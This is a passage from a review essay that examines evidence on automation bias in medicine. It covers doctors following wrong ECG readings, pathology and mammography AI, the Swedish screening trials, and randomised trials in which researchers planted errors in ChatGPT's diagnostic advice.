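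Measuring only how accurately doctors read tracings may also miss some of the harm. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave residents a single tracing with a short case history. For some of them, the tracing carried a computer reading that wrongly indicated ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The false reading made no difference to how residents interpreted the tracing, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others. Among residents who thought the tracing showed ischaemia, 54% of those who saw the false reading recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who did not. They may have treated the computer's agreement as independent confirmation, as Gaube and colleagues suggest radiologists do. The experiment shows that a wrong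 reading can change the treatment residents recommend without changing their diagnosis, though the size of the effect may be peculiar to the one tracing used.

### Wrong readings in patients

All these experiments end with a decision on paper, but *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) used medical records to find out what happened next. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of a stroke. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, so a false diagnosis exposes the patient to a risk of bleeding for no benefit.

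The researchers re-read 2,298 tracings that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, from 1,085 patients. The computer was wrong on 442 of them, from 382 patients. For 92 of these patients, the doctor who ordered the tracing did not correct the mistake. As a result, 39 received treatment they did not need, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the heart's rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. The false reading led to a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation in 43 patients.

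A written vignette cannot show how often doctors correct a computer's mistake in practice, or what happens to patients when they don't. The doctors in the series were treating real patients under the pressures of a hospital, and they corrected the mistake for about three in four patients. Fewer than half of the remaining patients received inappropriate treatment, so counting every accepted error as an injury would exaggerate the harm. But an experiment that ended with the first decision would miss the false diagnoses that stayed in patients' records, where they could influence doctors who never saw the original tracing.

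Doctors outside hospitals may catch fewer of the computer's mistakes. Lindow and colleagues examined six months of tracings from all 31 primary care centres in a Swedish region, which used the same ECG program and so were subject to the same faults. Of 988 computer readings of atrial fibrillation or the related rhythm atrial flutter, 89 were wrong. The records contained the primary care doctor's own interpretation in 77 of these cases, and the doctor had accepted the mistake in 36 of them (47%). In a hospital study, *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012), doctors left only about 15% of such mistakes uncorrected. Lindow and colleagues point out that primary care doctors have less training in reading ECGs and that several of the false readings were hard to detect.

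Twelve of the Swedish patients started anticoagulants they did not need, and the researchers found no major bleeding in their records. This offers little reassurance because, at the rates Lindow and colleagues cite (2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients a year), twelve patients would be expected to have a total of about half a major bleed or less in a year. Only a much larger series could measure how often such a mistake causes serious injury.

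Neither series can show how many of the mistakes the computer caused, because a doctor looking at an irregular tracing might have diagnosed atrial fibrillation without prompting. In the experiment by Tsai and colleagues, when the computer's diagnosis was wrong, residents misread 52% of the tracings if they saw it and 43% if they did not. On those figures, about five out of six of the mistakes made with the computer's diagnosis would have happened without it. That proportion may not apply to the patients in these series, because residents reading alone could have made different mistakes from the computer's, and those mistakes might not have led to anticoagulants. Both series also began with tracings that the computer had labelled as abnormal, so they exclude patients whose atrial fibrillation it missed and who may have gone without treatment.

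The closest these records come to human advice is nine cases in which the Swedish doctors consulted a cardiologist. The cardiologist corrected the computer's mistake every time. This is good evidence for asking a specialist, but it does not show how the doctors would have responded to a specialist who was wrong.

Doctors changed about 30% of the automated ECG readings in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, a study of 159,630 tracings from routine care. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, compared with 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years and 28.4% for those with more than 36. Because a change is not necessarily a correction, these rates do not show which group was better at catching mistakes.

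Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) predict in *Black Box Warning* that doctors will overlook LLMs' errors because people tend to defer to automated aids. They cite both the prescribing experiment and Bogun's series. The prediction may be correct, but neither study compares automated aids with human advisers.

### Correct decisions reversed after wrong advice

Researchers can separate the mistakes that advice causes from those that doctors would have made anyway by recording each doctor's answer before and after the advice. They then count the cases in which the doctor was right at first, saw wrong advice, and changed to a wrong answer. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) proposed this measure in a systematic review of automation bias that covered 74 papers, and called such a case a negative consultation. In a positive consultation, correct advice leads a doctor to change a wrong answer to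 a right one.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the medical studies in the review found negative consultations in 6% to 11% of cases. It also cites a pooled estimate that wrong computer advice raises the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. The experiment by Tsai and colleagues found a similar increase among residents, whose error rate rose by about a fifth, from 43% to 52%.

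Rosbach and colleagues applied the measure to pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. They asked 28 experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with a real AI model's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because a common genetic test needs at least that proportion of tumour cells to be reliable.

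Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 (about 7%) were negative consultations and 29 were positive ones, so by this measure the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good. Yet on average, the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentages with the AI's help. An estimate can move closer to the truth without crossing the 25% line, so whether the AI helped depends on whether the exact percentage matters or only which side of the line it falls on.

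The 7% is also a poor measure of how gullible the pathologists were, because it is a share of all estimates. These include cases where the AI was right or the pathologist was wrong from the start, neither of which could produce a negative consultation. If there were 100 cases in which the pathologist was initially right and the AI wrong, 38 reversals would mean that pathologists gave in to wrong advice in 38% of them. If there were 300 such cases, the figure would be about 13%. Such rates are therefore hard to compare across studies unless the advice was wrong equally often in each.

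Some of the 38 reversals may not have been due to the AI. Unaided estimates missed the true percentage by about 14 points on average, so a pathologist who judged the same image twice would sometimes give estimates on different sides of 25% by chance. Having some participants repeat the task without the AI would have shown how often this happens. In another way, though, the measure probably understates the problem, because people who must answer before they see the advice have to look at the evidence.

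Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring separately, as the effect of the AI's number on the pathologist's final estimate, so a pathologist could be strongly anchored without making a single reversal. In their statistical model, an increase of 10 points in the AI's figure raised the final estimate by 4.4 points, and the same increase in the pathologist's own earlier figure raised it by 5.5. Some of the apparent anchoring may instead reflect a more careful second look, which could also have brought the two figures closer together because both described the same tissue.

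For half of the images, the pathologists had a ten-second countdown. This increased the AI's pull from 4.1 to 4.8 points for every 10, but there were 19 reversals both with and without it. The reversed estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers interpret this as more severe automation bias under time pressure, but with only 19 cases in each group and wide variation within them, the difference could easily be due to chance.

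The researchers note that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, whereas the pathologists scored about 50%, and suggest that algorithm appreciation may explain the gap. However, the score they used for this comparison counts movement away from the advice as reliance on it. A pathologist who first said 40%, saw an AI estimate of 50% and settled on 30% would score 0.33, although the usual formula for weight on advice gives −1. The 30% figure also comes from other people doing other tasks, and none of the pathologists saw the same number labelled as a colleague's estimate.

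## Wrong computer suggestions on mammograms

Breast cancer screening gives researchers an unusual chance to compare how doctors respond to mistakes by a computer and by a colleague. In Sweden, two radiologists independently read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and one Stockholm hospital added an AI as a third reader. Its records show how radiologists responded to nearly 1,900 warnings from the AI alone and nearly 1,900 from a single radiologist. In the experiments with wrong suggestions on mammograms, as in those on ECGs, the suggestions came only from a computer.

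### Twelve planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of a simulated AI. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study, the software appeared to load and evaluate each image and show the result as a heatmap, but the researchers had planned which suggestions would be right. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

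Each suggestion was a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), the standard scale for summarizing a mammogram. Categories 1 and 2 mean the breast looks normal or has only a harmless finding. Category 3 means a finding is probably harmless and usually leads to a follow-up examination some months later. Categories 4 and 5 mean the radiologist suspects cancer and usually lead to a biopsy.

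The harm from a wrong category therefore varies widely. Rating a harmless cyst 1 instead of 2 does the patient no harm, but a cancer rated 2 instead of 4 may go undiagnosed for months. The accuracy figures from this experiment count both as errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with residents, avoids this problem by dividing the categories into three groups (1–2, 3 and 4–5) and accepting any answer in the correct group.

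The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The experience figures are each group's average experience reading mammograms and come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| | Experience | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
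| Moderately experienced (11) | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the AI was wrong but almost none when it was right. Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms right, although five people are too few for a precise estimate. The inexperienced readers were also significantly more likely than either other group to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, a mistake that tends to cause needless tests rather than missed cancers. Other experiments have found less deference. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a study from Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases.

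The AI was wrong on 30% of the second set of mammograms, but its advice may still have helped some readers. If the inexperienced readers were right on 79.7% of the 28 mammograms with a correct suggestion and 19.8% of the other 12, they were right on about 62% overall. The same calculation gives 71% for the very experienced readers. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not test the readers without the AI. Radiologists with five months' experience may well score below 62% on their own. An unaided score above 71% is easier to imagine for those with more than ten years' experience.

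None of the readers saw a wrong category attributed to a colleague, so the experiment cannot show whether a colleague's mistake would have misled them as much. The inexperienced readers rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at a median of two, but they might have rated a senior radiologist just as highly as the AI. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice did about as much harm when it was attributed to a radiologist as when it was attributed to an AI.

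### Cancers the computer did not mark

Concern about this kind of error is older than the current generation of AI. Computer-aided detection (CAD) is earlier software that marks parts of a mammogram that might show cancer. *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) explains that these marks, called prompts, are supposed to stop readers from overlooking something. A reader who finds no prompt should search the image as carefully as before.

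*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compares mammogram readers who had CAD output with readers who did not. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms, half of which showed cancer, with the CAD output available, and decided whether to call each woman back for further tests. The researchers had chosen the mammograms so that the output was wrong for half of the cancers. Another 19 readers later examined the same mammograms without the output. The readers with CAD detected a significantly smaller share of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers that CAD had failed to mark correctly.

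This comparison includes the unaided baseline that Dratsch's experiment lacked. But the researchers ran the second half only to explain unexpected results in the first, and different people took part in each, so the readers without CAD might have been more skilled. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) avoids this problem because it reanalysed data from 50 readers who had all interpreted the same 180 mammograms both with and without CAD. According to Roy and colleagues' summary, CAD raised sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader detects) by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were least able to tell cancers from normal images, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were most able.

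An average over all 50 readers would have hidden this contrast. But six readers is a small group, and if the researchers chose them by their unaided results, chance alone would make them look somewhat worse the second time. The finding also seems to conflict with a conference report by Barnes (2008), in which readers with better unaided judgement were *less* likely to change their answers because of incorrect CAD marks. Both may be true, because a skilled reader can examine a wrongly marked spot and dismiss it, but has no mark to examine when the computer misses a cancer.

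Recent work with a commercial AI fits this explanation. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and the same cases six weeks later with software from the company Lunit, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included many of the software's real mistakes: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 cases without cancer in which it had marked something.

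On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. This loss of 32 percentage points is about as large as the loss that faulty prescribing software caused among Lyell's medical students. But on the AI's false alarms, the readers did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39% of the cases compared with 21% without it. In the notation used earlier, *L* was large for missed cancers and negative for false alarms.

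Wrong marks oddly made people more accurate, and an example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why they might. The software marked three places on a normal mammogram and gave them suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers flagged this image without the AI, but only two did with it. The researchers counted the marks as a false alarm, but a reader who had worried about the image might find a score of 35 reassuring. In RSNA, Dratsch recommends displaying the AI's confidence to protect against automation bias. The ten mammogram readers saw such scores and still missed more cancers, though the software can't display a score for a cancer it hasn't marked.

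A simpler possible explanation for both changes is that the readers were less inclined to flag anything in the second round. They would then have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms whatever the AI displayed. The AI-assisted round always came second, so a group that read the images twice without AI would have helped to test this.

The eye-tracking results are relevant to Skitka's suggestion that people follow a computer's mistakes because they never look at the other evidence. On the cancers the AI had missed, the readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' interpretation that the readers put less effort into searching. They may have, but the rate fell by only about 6% while sensitivity nearly halved, so most of the loss probably has another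 cause. The readers either looked in the wrong places or looked at the tumour and did not recognise it.

### A radiologist or an AI as the other reader

The Stockholm trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to a comparison with human advice (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and an AI each read every mammogram without seeing the others' results. If any of them flagged the image, two radiologists, not necessarily the original readers, discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. They could see the AI's score and markings during the discussion.

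The AI, also from Lunit, flagged an image if its score reached 53.4 out of 100, a much higher threshold than the 10 that produced a visible mark in Taib's experiment. All 11 of the hospital's breast radiologists took part. Their median experience was 17 years.

In a later analysis, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) grouped 5,489 flagged examinations by which readers had flagged them. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

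| Flagged by | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 0.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) | 9.7 |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) | 28.3 |

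The panel recalled women about three times as often after a warning from one radiologist as after a warning from the AI, but the women recalled because of the AI were over six times as likely to have cancer.

By the same counts, among women in whom doctors found no cancer, the panel recalled 67 of the 1,867 flagged by the AI alone (3.6%) and 254 of the 1,849 flagged by one radiologist alone (13.7%). It therefore accepted a radiologist's false alarm nearly four times as often as the AI's. If doctors generally found a computer's mistakes harder to reject than a person's, the panel should have accepted the AI's false alarms more often.

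The panel also gave little weight to the absence of an AI flag. When two radiologists flagged an image and the AI did not, the panel recalled the woman more than half the time. The two groups flagged only by radiologists contained 18 cancers, and the panel would have missed all of them if it had taken the absence of an AI flag as proof that the breast was healthy.

However, the AI and the radiologists were not equally flawed, because they raised their false alarms on different images. Two radiologists had already passed each image that only the AI flagged, whereas one radiologist and the AI had passed each image that only one radiologist flagged. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the panel more inclined to dismiss the AI's warnings, since its members knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. The panel may have been trusting those colleagues rather than distrusting the AI.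 A radiologist who had flagged an image could also be on the panel and argue for a recall, which the AI could not do.

Radiologists may also agree with each other because they notice the same things. A suspicious shadow that one radiologist sees will probably be visible to the panel too, while the AI may respond to a pattern that no radiologist can make out. The researchers acknowledge, in a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, that the signs in the AI's cases may be "less obvious for a radiologist". A panel that misses a faint sign is misreading the image, and it might make the same mistake if a colleague had pointed to the sign.

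### Did the panel trust the AI too little?

The difference in cancer rates, 22% against 3.4%, suggests that the panel set a higher bar for the AI's warnings and recalled only the most convincing of them. If the panel had demanded the same degree of suspicion before every recall, one might expect the two groups of recalled women to have cancer about equally often. Medigate News' *Despite strong performance from AI, fewer recalls from AI-flagged cases* also presents the result as a "trust gap". This interpretation suits Lunit, which reimbursed the hospital's costs for the trial.

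But the cancer rate among recalled women is an average, which can mislead here. Perhaps the AI flagged about 20 obvious cancers and hundreds of images with nothing wrong, while the images radiologists flagged were nearly all borderline. A panel applying the same standard to everyone would then find many more cancers per recall in the AI's group. Whether the panel should have recalled more women from that group depends on the cancer rate among those it came closest to recalling.

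If the panel had recalled women flagged by the AI at the same rate as women flagged by one radiologist, it would have recalled about 182 more of the AI-flagged women. About six of those 182 would need to have had cancer for the extra recalls to find cancer as often as recalls prompted by a radiologist. It is unknown whether that many did, because the hospital sent these women home without further tests. The researchers planned a follow-up to look for cancers that appeared later, which would provide some evidence.

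The same figures would also fit a panel that trusted colleagues too much. When two radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, the panel recalled 360 women to find nine cancers, or 40 for each cancer. When the AI and one radiologist flagged it, the panel recalled only four women for each cancer found. But if the panel had ignored the two radiologists, it would have missed those nine cancers, so whether it trusted them too much depends on how many needless recalls are acceptable to find one cancer.

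The workflow probably kept deference to the AI low. The radiologists who read the mammograms first could not see the AI's result, so the absence of a warning could not discourage them from searching, as it may have done in Taib's experiment. The panel's task was then to question every warning. A radiologist working alone with the AI's marks already on the screen has neither protection, so the Stockholm results are weak evidence of what that radiologist would do.

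### Net effect in screening programmes

The AI was still useful despite the greater caution towards it. Because all three readers assessed every image, the researchers could work out what different combinations of readers would have found. One radiologist with the AI would have detected 261 cancers and recalled 1,556 women for tests, compared with 250 cancers and 1,629 recalls for two radiologists. These figures are reconstructions, though, since the panel always had the AI's output, even for images that only radiologists had flagged.

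The 32-point loss in Taib's experiment applies only to cancers that the AI misses, so its overall effect depends on how often the AI misses them. The software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in that test (35%). At that rate, the AI would have to raise sensitivity by about 17 points on the other cancers to offset the loss. In Stockholm, it failed to flag 23 of the 269 cancers that doctors found (9%), and at that rate a gain of about 3 points would be enough. The true proportion must be higher than 9%, because the count excludes cancers that all three readers missed. If it were 20%, the AI would need a gain of 8 points.

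MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish screening programme with 105,934 participants, measured the net effect directly. Half had standard screening with two radiologists. For the other half, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Omission errors seem most likely among the lower scores, because only one radiologist read these images, which the AI had already rated as less risky.

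*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, summarizes the trial's results. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced readings by 44%. The final analysis, published in 2026, added interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

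These figures already include the effect of any automation bias the AI caused among the radiologists. If they missed some cancers because the AI gave a low score, they found enough others to make up for it. The trial cannot show how many cancers they missed this way, or whether another arrangement would have prevented those misses while keeping the gain. It also does not compare the AI with an equally flawed human. Standard screening used two radiologists with their own error rates, so MASAI is evidence about which screening method to choose rather than about whether people trust computers too much.

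The benefit may also be smaller than the rise in sensitivity implies. AusDoc's headline gives a 12% cut in interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial established only that AI screening was not appreciably worse. Because women were assigned at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the AI group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000.

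For every seven extra cancers found at screening, roughly one fewer appeared before the next round. Some of the other six would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them exposed women to unnecessary treatment. Chance may also explain part of the gap. All seven count toward the AI's measured sensitivity. As Sánchez points out, none of the MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of cancers that would never have caused harm.

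The interval cancer rate also gives a baseline for the 1,800 women in Stockholm whom only the AI flagged and the panel did not recall. At the rate in MASAI's standard group, about three of them would develop an interval cancer even if the AI's warnings had no predictive value. Ten or more such cancers would be good evidence that the panel dismissed too many warnings. Five or six could easily be due to chance, so even a complete follow-up may not settle whether these radiologists trusted the AI too little.

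## Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice to physicians

The Stockholm radiologists read each mammogram before they could see the AI's result, a protection that a doctor who asks ChatGPT about a patient doesn't have. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025; published in NEJM AI in 2026) is a randomised trial of what happens when ChatGPT's answer is wrong. The researchers recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output.

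Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients from written vignettes. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for 22 randomly chosen physicians. The other 22 received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the planted errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that a trained doctor should be able to identify.

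### Scores and results

For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the diagnosis they thought most likely, and up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis and each correct finding earned one point, and a next step earned half a point or a full point. The diagnosis they thought most likely earned 18 points if it was the best answer, 9 if it was a reasonable alternative, and none if it was wrong. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

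| | Error-free advice | Errors in half the advice | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model and are somewhat larger than the simple ones, which are 11.6 and 14.4 points.

If each diagnosis could earn one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, the maximum score was 30 points, and the most likely diagnosis made up 60% of it. On that assumption, the drop of 18.3 percentage points in the diagnosis score accounts for 11 of the 14 percentage points lost overall, and the score for the rest of the answer fell by only about 7.5 percentage points. Physicians who named the wrong disease apparently still listed some sensible alternatives and tests, and a sensible test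 may reveal the mistake before it harms the patient.

An earlier plan for the trial, in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the most likely diagnosis no more than two points. The diagnosis would then have made up less than a tenth of the score, and the same answers might have produced a gap of only 8 or 9 points. The heavier weighting was already in the registry while the trial was recruiting, so the researchers probably didn't choose it because of the results. It is defensible, since treatment usually follows from the diagnosis, but the size of the headline figure depends on it.

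### How much damage the errors did

The 14-point difference is an average over all six vignettes, but the two groups received different advice on only three. If they did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores on the flawed vignettes by about 28 points. Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7 in the other group), as one would expect if some answers lost most of their marks and others lost none.

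Physicians did not have to consult ChatGPT, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups did. Those who never saw the errors could not be misled by them, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice must have been larger than the average of 28 points. If physicians opened 70% of the flawed recommendations, the loss was about 40 points for each one they read (28 divided by 0.7). If some of the 70% consulted ChatGPT on only a few cases, the loss per reading was larger still. However, physicians may have opened the advice mainly when they were unsure, and those confident enough to ignore it might have lost less by reading it.

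Because doctors could choose whether to consult the LLM, the average effect is smaller than the effect of reading a wrong answer. That choice also makes the trial more realistic than experiments that show everyone the computer's answer. The results give hospitals little reason to expect that doctors will consult an LLM only when they can judge its answer.

The trial compared physicians who got flawed advice from ChatGPT with physicians who got error-free advice from it, which makes the damage look larger than a comparison with no advice would. As in the X-ray experiment, the 28-point difference is therefore *G* + *L*, the gain from good advice plus the loss from bad advice. Separating the two requires a group without ChatGPT, and other studies suggest very different splits.

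Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to an LLM improved physicians' diagnoses of similar vignettes. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. If good advice also raised scores by only 2 points in Pakistan, harm from the planted errors would account for 26 of the 28 points. But the LLM working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians could have gained more from using it than they did. Physicians who receive a finished recommendation may gain more.

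*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an LLM system that retrieves passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table splits the results by whether CORA was right, using figures calculated from the study's counts.

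| CORA's answer | Decisions | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73.4%) | 577 (89.6%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52.2%) | 31 (33.7%) |

Here *G* is about 16 points and *L* about 18.5. CORA was wrong in one decision out of eight, so its good advice easily outweighed its bad advice, even if each loss is weighted three times as heavily as a gain. If the 28 points in Pakistan split in the same proportion, about 15 points were damage and 13 were help that the physicians missed.

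For physicians with errors in half their advice, the net effect of having ChatGPT is (*G* − *L*)/2. That is a loss of 12 points if good advice added 2 points, but only about 1 point if it added 13. The trial is therefore good evidence that the errors mattered, but it does not establish that physicians given three wrong recommendations and three right ones would have done better without ChatGPT.

Planted errors also differ from real ones. In the table, physicians who had not yet seen any advice were right on 73% of the questions that CORA answered correctly and on only 52% of those it got wrong. A real system tends to fail on questions that are hard for doctors too. On those questions, doctors start with fewer correct answers that bad advice could change, but they are probably less able to recognise the mistake. Researchers who plant errors in cases that doctors can solve may overestimate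 the damage from a typical real error.

### A colleague's mistake might have done the same

In a 2026 reply in NEJM AI, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the effect found in the trial resembles that of any inaccurate information, including a colleague's, so "automation bias" is an incomplete description of it.

They have a good case, because nobody in the trial received the same wrong recommendation from a person. An experienced doctor's written opinion might have misled these physicians just as badly. The evidence from medicine, chiefly the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, shows no clear difference between advice labeled as coming from a computer and advice labeled as coming from a person, though it could have missed a modest one.

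The word "incomplete" is fairer than "wrong". The term "automation bias" can apply even if people would have checked a colleague's advice no more carefully. If the physicians in Pakistan accepted ChatGPT's diagnosis without comparing it with the vignette, the term describes what they did but not why they did it. The reason might be anchoring, or a habit of accepting any expert opinion that sounds reasonable.

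Even the description goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the graders saw the physicians' answers but not their reasoning. A physician who copied ChatGPT's diagnosis without thinking would have lost the same marks as one who compared it carefully with the symptoms and found it convincing. A reminder to check would probably not help the second physician, who had already checked.

The trial had no human adviser for comparison, but several of its claims still hold. The researchers assigned the physicians at random, so the planted errors likely caused the lower scores. Physicians given the errors did worse than those given correct advice, even though all of them had trained in evaluating LLM output and could ignore the recommendations. Because they all had the training, the trial cannot show whether it helped, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also does not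 support the claim that trust in computers caused the lower scores, or that ChatGPT is more dangerous than a colleague who makes the same mistakes.

A new trial could test that last claim by using the same vignettes and attributing the same recommendations to ChatGPT for some physicians and to an experienced doctor for others, as Gaube and colleagues did with X-rays. It should also include a third group with no adviser, which their experiment lacked. If wrong advice does about as much harm under both labels, Zwaan and colleagues are right that the computer adds none. If wrong advice does clearly more harm under the ChatGPT label, and correct advice doesn't help more under that label, trust in computers makes errors more harmful.

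Such a trial would have to be much larger than the one in Pakistan. The published standard deviations imply that scores on the flawed vignettes varied by about 35 points. With that much variation, the trial would need around 500 physicians, each judging three flawed vignettes with an adviser, to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the labels, or about 130 to detect a 10-point difference. The group without an adviser would require additional physicians.

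The researchers should let physicians choose whether to consult each adviser, and record which advice each physician opens. Physicians might give ChatGPT and a colleague equal weight once they have read the advice, but consult ChatGPT twice as often because it is quick and asking it causes no embarrassment. If reading a wrong answer lowers a physician's score by 40 points, an adviser consulted on 70% of cases lowers the average score by 28 points, and one consulted on 35% lowers it by 14. ChatGPT would then do twice the damage even though physicians trusted its individual answers no more than the colleague's. An experiment that shows everyone the advice would miss this difference, and researchers who compare only average scores might mistake it for a difference in how carefully physicians check the advice.

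### A warning light beside the answer

In 2026 Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a remedy in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each assessed six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes for every physician. Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The other half also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, along with a percentage and a coloured light that indicated how far to trust each recommendation.

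The colour of the light depended on how confident other LLMs were in the recommendation. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a copy of the registry entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence, and the system averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 80% would average just over 88% and produce a red light. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

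Physicians who received both the accuracy figure and the coloured light scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because warnings and training have done little against automation bias elsewhere. But the interval includes effects too small to matter much, and the trial did not test the figure and the light separately, so it is unclear which of them helped.

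The 7.6 points also average results from three vignettes with correct advice and three with wrong advice. If the light made no difference when ChatGPT was right, it raised scores by about 15 points when ChatGPT was wrong. But it may also have made physicians suspicious of good advice. A loss of 5 points on the correct recommendations and a gain of about 20 on the wrong ones would give the same average.

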